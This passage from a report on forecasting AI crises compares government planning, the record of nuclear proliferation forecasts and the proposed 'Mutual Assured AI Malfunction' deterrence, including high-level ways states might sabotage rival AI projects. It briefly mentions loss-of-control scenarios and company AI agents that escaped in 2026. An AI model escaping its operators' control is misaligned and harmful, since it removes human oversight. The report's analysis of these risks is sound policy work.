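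A more demanding government could require *E* = 3, which counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the outcome of the crisis. In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came top under nearly every rule. The exception was *E* = 3, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use met in 32%. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment helps decisively in fewer.

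These results are very tentative, as the team itself says. It rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

The easiest recommendations to carry out are to decide in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, and to check the government's working relationships with AI companies and allies. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from the think tank Chatham House that found governments built these relationships only once the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 were under way. The events of 2026 support this advice, because it isn't obvious who would take charge if another company's agents escaped. By December the White House had its Force and the Justice Department had its task force. Lieu's bill would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security, while the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would create a regulator in the Commerce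 Department.

The method also takes a lot of work. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios requires 1,820 judgments, or 5,460 if three experts rate each combination. Experts would have to repeat much of this as AI changes. Otherwise the results could go out of date but stay in use, like an American list of disaster scenarios from the mid-2000s that kept shaping the government's plans long after the threats had changed.

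A government that buys only the capabilities useful in almost every scenario may also be unprepared for the worst cases. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. A government that had built only half of them might get very little protection for its money. All but one of the 13 would usually need preparation before the crisis, so officials couldn't count on improvising the missing ones.

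Capability-based planning reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to choose the scenarios, and any bias in that choice carries over into the plan. Of the 15 scenarios on the American list, 12 were about terrorism. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the most common kind of crisis in the library then counts the most. Raters also have to guess whether a measure would work in a situation no government has faced, and how companies, the public and other countries would respond.

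The method also doesn't cover when to build the more expensive capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues left timing out deliberately and call the omission a real limitation. A finance minister with a fixed budget would still want to know whether the crisis is more likely next year or in ten years.

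## Forecasts of nuclear spread and of sabotage between AI rivals

AI crises are too recent to show whether anyone can forecast what governments will do ten or twenty years ahead, but forecasts about nuclear weapons have a much longer record. Scientists and officials began forecasting who would build these weapons before anyone had tested one, and most of the dates they gave have passed.

### The Franck Report

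In June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists on the American bomb project in Chicago sent the government a forecast of what would follow. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States would lose its nuclear monopoly within a few years whatever it did, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. It predicted that without an international agreement, an arms race would start "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even.

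The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Professional intelligence analysts had predicted the date much less accurately than the scientists. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of six decades of nuclear forecasts, recounts that in 1948 American analysts thought mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that estimate in a report published five days before the Soviet test. The scientists were less accurate about when the Soviet Union would draw even with the United States. If drawing even means having as many warheads, it took until the late 1970s.

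The Chicago scientists forecast a rival government's response better than they forecast their own field. They wrote that in ten years an atomic bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful, and in March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with 750 times that force. The Chicago group may not, however, have known what colleagues at other sites expected.

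They were less accurate about how the public would react. They were certain that Americans, once they understood the weapon, would support every attempt to make its use impossible. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved of the bombings. Approving of those bombings is not quite the same as opposing efforts to prevent future ones, but the result hardly suggests the revulsion they expected. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had just declared war on it too, and historians still disagree about which mattered more.

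The Soviet forecast was probably the easiest of these, because Moscow had an obvious reason to want the bomb and the means to build it. The oil producers that Shell's planners studied were in a similar position, with a clear motive and the means to act on it.

### Kennedy's warning and the actual counts

By the early 1960s the main question was how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. A month later Kennedy said publicly, in Yusuf's paraphrase, that there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s.

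| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear powers within ten years | 2 (China and Israel) |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s | 3 by the end of 1979 (China, Israel and India) |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 32 nuclear states by 1995 | 8 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 more countries with the potential and incentives to build nuclear explosives | 2 built them (Pakistan and South Africa) |

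These counts include Israel, which has never declared its weapons, and Pakistan, which hadn't yet tested any in 1995. South Africa had dismantled its bombs by then. The forecasts were far too high even as warnings, but we can't calculate Brier scores for them because none came with a probability, and McNamara and Kennedy spoke only of what might happen.

Yusuf finds that every country that got the bomb had appeared on at least one list of likely nuclear states, but some of the lists had 20 or more names, so this is weak evidence of foresight. The predicted dates were often too early or too late. A 1957 estimate put China's first test after 1967, but it came in 1964. A 1966 estimate put India's first test in 1967, but it came in 1974.

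A 1962 forecast by Beaton and John Maddox did much better. They listed ten countries that would soon be able to build a bomb, and noted when each could do so and how its government felt about it. They described China as wanting nuclear weapons, India and Israel as keeping the option open, and the other seven as hostile, uncertain or content to rely on allies. Of the ten, only China, India and Israel went on to build the bomb.

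After China's nuclear test, Beaton changed his mind and forecast 32 nuclear states, only four years after the list that had picked out the right three. In his memorandum, McNamara also rated countries' motives. Apart from France, which already had the bomb, he gave his highest ratings to China, Israel and Egypt, and two of those three built a bomb within the decade. So the information needed for a decent political forecast existed in 1963, but Kennedy's public figure, the one people remember, left out the ratings.

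### Treaties, alliances and pressure

The highest forecasts of nuclear spread were based on which countries *could* build a bomb. A 1960 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group, measured countries' industry and technical skills and found 12 that could produce plutonium weapons within five years. In the same year, Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was able to.

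Capable countries then had several reasons to hold back, which CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) divides into treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions for countries caught trying to build nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. West Germany and Japan, which appeared on many of the early lists, stayed under American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both on the CIA's 1975 list, to give up their weapons work.

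In a 1960 estimate, American intelligence analysts predicted that European countries would resist building their own nuclear weapons as long as American guarantees remained credible. By 1966, analysts no longer listed any developed country among the most likely to build them, and named only India as able to do so in the next several years. These were in effect conditional forecasts, and they were more accurate than the headline counts because they included what would keep the number of nuclear states down.

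Some of the barriers exist partly because the forecasts were frightening, which would make Kennedy's warning a reflexive forecast. McNamara's memorandum, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", was meant to compare two futures and help choose between them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August. Yusuf thinks mistaken projections had a lasting effect on American policy, including the policy that led to the 1970 treaty.

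The warnings do not explain the whole difference between 25 and three. Sweden and Switzerland had domestic arguments about the bomb, and many countries on the lists had never wanted one. Forecasters also kept making the same mistake after the treaty was in force, when they had less excuse for leaving it out of their forecasts. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) suggests a reason: American experts and policymakers shared a view of nuclear history, the "proliferation paradigm", that shaped how they saw both past and future.

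According to History News Network, Michael O'Hanlon and Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution have argued that Kennedy's number may turn out to be "premature, not wrong" if the United States fails to protect Ukraine. But Kennedy gave a decade, and without that deadline his forecast could never be proven wrong or help anyone plan.

### American forecasts of Soviet missiles

Forecasting how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy looks more like extrapolating a trend, since missiles can be counted. In 1957 American intelligence expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. In 1960 it expected about 700 by mid-1963, but by then the force was levelling off at around 209 launchers.

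The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found the opposite error in the years that followed. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared forecasts that US defence secretaries had published since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. There were 51 forecasts of missiles and bombers, most given as a range. The Soviet total exceeded the middle of the range in 49 cases and the top in 42.

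The Soviet missile force passed 1,000 launchers in 1969 and reached about 1,500 in 1971, though Yusuf writes that it stayed at 209 until the end of the 1960s. An air force estimate of 1,450 launchers, which he presents as a wild exaggeration, was therefore about right for the end of the period it covered.

Wohlstetter wanted to show that American exaggeration hadn't driven the arms race, and his choice of starting year helped his case by leaving out the 1950s. His 51 forecasts also overlap heavily, so underestimating the same build-up every year for a decade is one repeated mistake, not many separate ones. Still, it is odd that the mistake lasted so long when new satellite photographs arrived every year. One plausible explanation is that analysts embarrassed by the missing missiles of 1961 became too cautious.

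American analysts then began to overestimate Soviet forces again. Between 1974 and 1986, their forecasts gave too early a date for at least 10 of 17 new Soviet weapon systems to enter service. They also projected that the Soviet Union would modernise 93% of its strategic forces in the decade to 1985, but it modernised 56%.

Engineers on both sides understood how to build these missiles. The number built depended on how much Soviet leaders chose to spend, so forecasts of that number were partly forecasts of a response. Even an analyst with photographs of every silo could not know how many missiles Soviet leaders would order next.

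### Experts who could see 25 years ahead

The best evidence that long-range political forecasting can work comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions.

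Participants counted as experts if they had worked on the subject. There were four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine border experts. Everyone else was a well-educated generalist. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of 0.1.

The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The base-rate rule assigns every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

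| Years ahead | Nuclear: base-rate rule | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: base-rate rule | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of the base-rate rule, and the generalists' was a fifth lower. On borders, experts did no better than generalists, and both groups' error was only about an eighth lower than the rule's. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

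In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports another measure, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The nuclear experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, so looking further ahead hardly affected their ability to tell the countries apart. Scores for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over the same span.

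The experts' average 25-year probabilities were 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers. They gave 52% to Iran, 37% to Iraq, and no more than 6% each to Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Adding up the probabilities for every candidate gives an expected total of about 3.8 new declared nuclear powers for the experts and about 4.0 for the generalists, against an actual three. Both totals were far closer than Kennedy's, but the generalists spread theirs over the wrong countries.

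Tetlock and colleagues take up a suggestion from the political scientist Daniel Treisman that border changes were harder to forecast because the spread of nuclear weapons has clearer causes. A country needs the technology, the money and leaders who think the bomb is worth the penalties, and an expert can check these one at a time. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people know the politics of both Sudan and Quebec. The nuclear experts had also seen the treaty and the alliances at work for decades, which gave them an advantage over the forecasters of 1963.

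The result depends on only three countries that changed status, and two of them were already close to doing so. India had exploded a device in 1974, and by 1997 Pakistan was widely thought able to build a bomb. The 75% for India is the average of just four experts' forecasts from 1988. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. When they recalculated the results as if Iran had become a nuclear power, the experts still came out ahead.

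The experts were also much better at forecasting whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power than anyone was at forecasting when. Yusuf writes that virtually nobody expected India's tests in 1998, although the four experts had thought a declaration likely within 25 years. The two are compatible, because a 75% chance spread evenly over 25 years is only about 5% in any one year.

### Deterrence by sabotage

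Most nuclear forecasts of recent decades were made while deterrence was in place. Under *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being hit first, so neither attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a counterpart for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

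Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from what a government would fear if a rival were close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it. Either could threaten the government's survival, so the government would rather sabotage the project than wait. Each side knows the other would do this, so it holds back. They think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable. They give no probability or date, so the claim can't be scored, but it depends on four steps that can be examined separately.

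A state first has to notice that a rival is making a dangerous bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to detect such a bid, since AI companies employ many people and guard their secrets poorly. They care most about signs that AI is taking over AI research and improving itself. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this would be hard to see from outside and might leave too little time to act, so he argues for earlier and clearer warning lines. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that espionage could reveal enough.

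The nuclear record supports Abecassis's view. American agencies were four years off in forecasting the first Soviet bomb, and were surprised that China's first device used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. They also reported hundreds of missiles that didn't exist. In AI, METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress surprised even full-time forecasters.

False alarms would be a problem even for very good forecasters. Suppose a government had acted whenever one of Tetlock's nuclear experts gave a country at least a 30% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within five years. It would have acted on 82% of the 11 forecasts about countries that did declare themselves, all of them about Pakistan, and on only 4% of the other 281. That is nine correct warnings and about eleven false ones, so a government that sabotaged a rival on every such warning would be wrong more often than right.

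Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe several ways a state could disable a rival's AI project. Insiders could tamper with training data, and hackers could quietly spoil a training run or attack a data centre's cooling and power. As a last resort, the state could fire missiles at the data centre, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that a state could rely on such attacks, particularly if a rival spreads its AI work across many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang counter that large AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect.

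Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, as a model of covert sabotage. The worm did destroy centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Sabotage that delays a rival by some months may be enough if the race is very close, but it doesn't end the project. A trained model may also be harder to destroy than a centrifuge, because its owner can store copies elsewhere.

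For the threat of sabotage to work, the rival has to believe that the attack would come. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would come first, against a country that hasn't attacked anybody and may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was always loose and that the argument doesn't depend on it. The original proposal also calls for building data centres far from cities and having governments explain in advance how they would escalate, to lower the stakes.

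Past cases partly support the doubters. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before the 1964 test but decided not to, and it didn't attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s either. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The reference-class problem arises again because a Chinese attack on American data centres, or the reverse, would resemble the American cases in the strength of the target and the Israeli cases in the kind of attack.

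Even a credible threat of sabotage works only if the other side responds by holding back, and it could instead hide its project, protect it better or hurry to finish. Holding back also requires knowing where the lines are, and Abecassis complains that they are unclear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree on which projects are threatening and which are ordinary uses of AI, and eventually allow inspections. That would help, but it means the deterrent works best between governments that are already cooperating.

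A small calculation shows how much the last step demands of the others. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops a bid. It is the product of the chance that the rival detects the bid, the chance that it then attacks, and the chance that the attack works. A state that makes the bid gains *v* if it succeeds and loses *l* if the rival stops it. If it holds back, it loses *r*, because someone else may get there first. Holding back is the better choice when

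$$q > \frac{v + r}{v + l}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal and holding back leaves the state no worse off, *q* must be above 0.5 to deter it, so the chances of detection, attack and success must average nearly 80%. With chances of 80%, 50% and 60%, *q* is only 0.24 and the state goes ahead. If holding back leaves the state worse off by half of what success would gain, *q* must exceed 0.75 and the three chances must average about 91%.

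The numbers are invented, and leaders may be far more afraid of sabotage than this example assumes. If losing the project also meant a war, *l* could be many times larger than *v*, and a small chance of attack would be enough to deter them. But a forecaster can't say whether deterrence will hold without knowing all of these values as the two governments see them. As in the inspection game between a smuggler and an export agency, better information about one side isn't enough to predict what either will do.

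### What players do in AI races

Since nobody has seen a race to superintelligence, some researchers have used role-playing games to simulate one. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, choosing policies and research projects over several rounds as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

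The facilitators saw several patterns repeatedly. Races made the situation more dangerous, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Teams reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes generally required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

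If agreements tend to come under strain, deterrence by sabotage may be hard to maintain, because it needs agreed limits and inspections. The importance of cybersecurity fits the idea that states would interfere with each other's projects, though stealing a model to speed up one's own work is a very different aim from sabotaging a rival's model to slow it down.

The games are weak evidence about what states would do, for much the same reasons as RAND's exercise on an AI crisis. Players don't live with the consequences of a war they start. Real leaders have to consider voters, generals and their own survival, and they have months to consult people instead of a few minutes. The rules also shape the results, so a game designed to make racing dangerous will lead players to conclude that it is.

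Running 43 games doesn't remove these problems, because all the games share the same basic design. The lessons also come from what facilitators noticed, and people remember dramatic betrayals more easily than uneventful periods when everyone kept a treaty. The patterns are best used as a list of things to ask about, and the share of games that ended in conflict shouldn't be treated as the probability of a real conflict.

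### How far nuclear history applies to AI

Forecasters often compare AI to nuclear weapons because they are the clearest example of rival states competing over a dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and AI requires advanced chips, all of which few countries can make. With both technologies, outsiders have tended to judge a rival by what it could do, since its intentions are harder to see.

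The differences between nuclear weapons and AI affect base rates most. Three of the ten countries that Beaton and Maddox listed in 1962 built the bomb, but that 30% rate is a poor guide to how many countries able to build advanced AI will do so. A bomb earns no money, and an ally's protection can replace much of its value. AI brings in revenue, helps with ordinary work and comes mainly from private companies, so a promise of protection from Washington would give a country much less reason to do without it.

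Nuclear weapons also have a fairly clear threshold. A test explosion shakes the ground and usually leaves radioactive traces, which is how the United States learned of the Soviet test within weeks. Tetlock's team could score its questions because a country either had declared and tested a weapon or hadn't. There is no equivalent moment when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and two well-informed governments could disagree about whether such a bid had begun.

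The nuclear record offers very little evidence about how often great powers sabotage each other's programmes. If the relevant cases are the Soviet programme of the 1940s and the Chinese one of the 1960s, the United States attacked neither. With only two cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of attack runs from zero to 84%.

The long absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the risk had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been about 44%. Tetlock's nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear use in the ten years after 1997, while the generalists gave 13%. The experts scored better because no weapon was used, but they would have scored worse if one had been. Someone who copies nuclear deterrence for AI because it has worked so far can't tell from this record whether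 deterrence made war unlikely or war was avoided by luck.

The methods of nuclear forecasting apply to AI better than its base rates do. The good nuclear forecasts named particular countries, considered what each government wanted as well as what it could build, and gave a probability with a deadline. An AI version might ask how likely China is to carry out a publicly confirmed cyberattack on an American AI data centre by the end of 2030. That question leaves out secret sabotage, which may be the most likely kind, but forecasters could later check whether they had been right.
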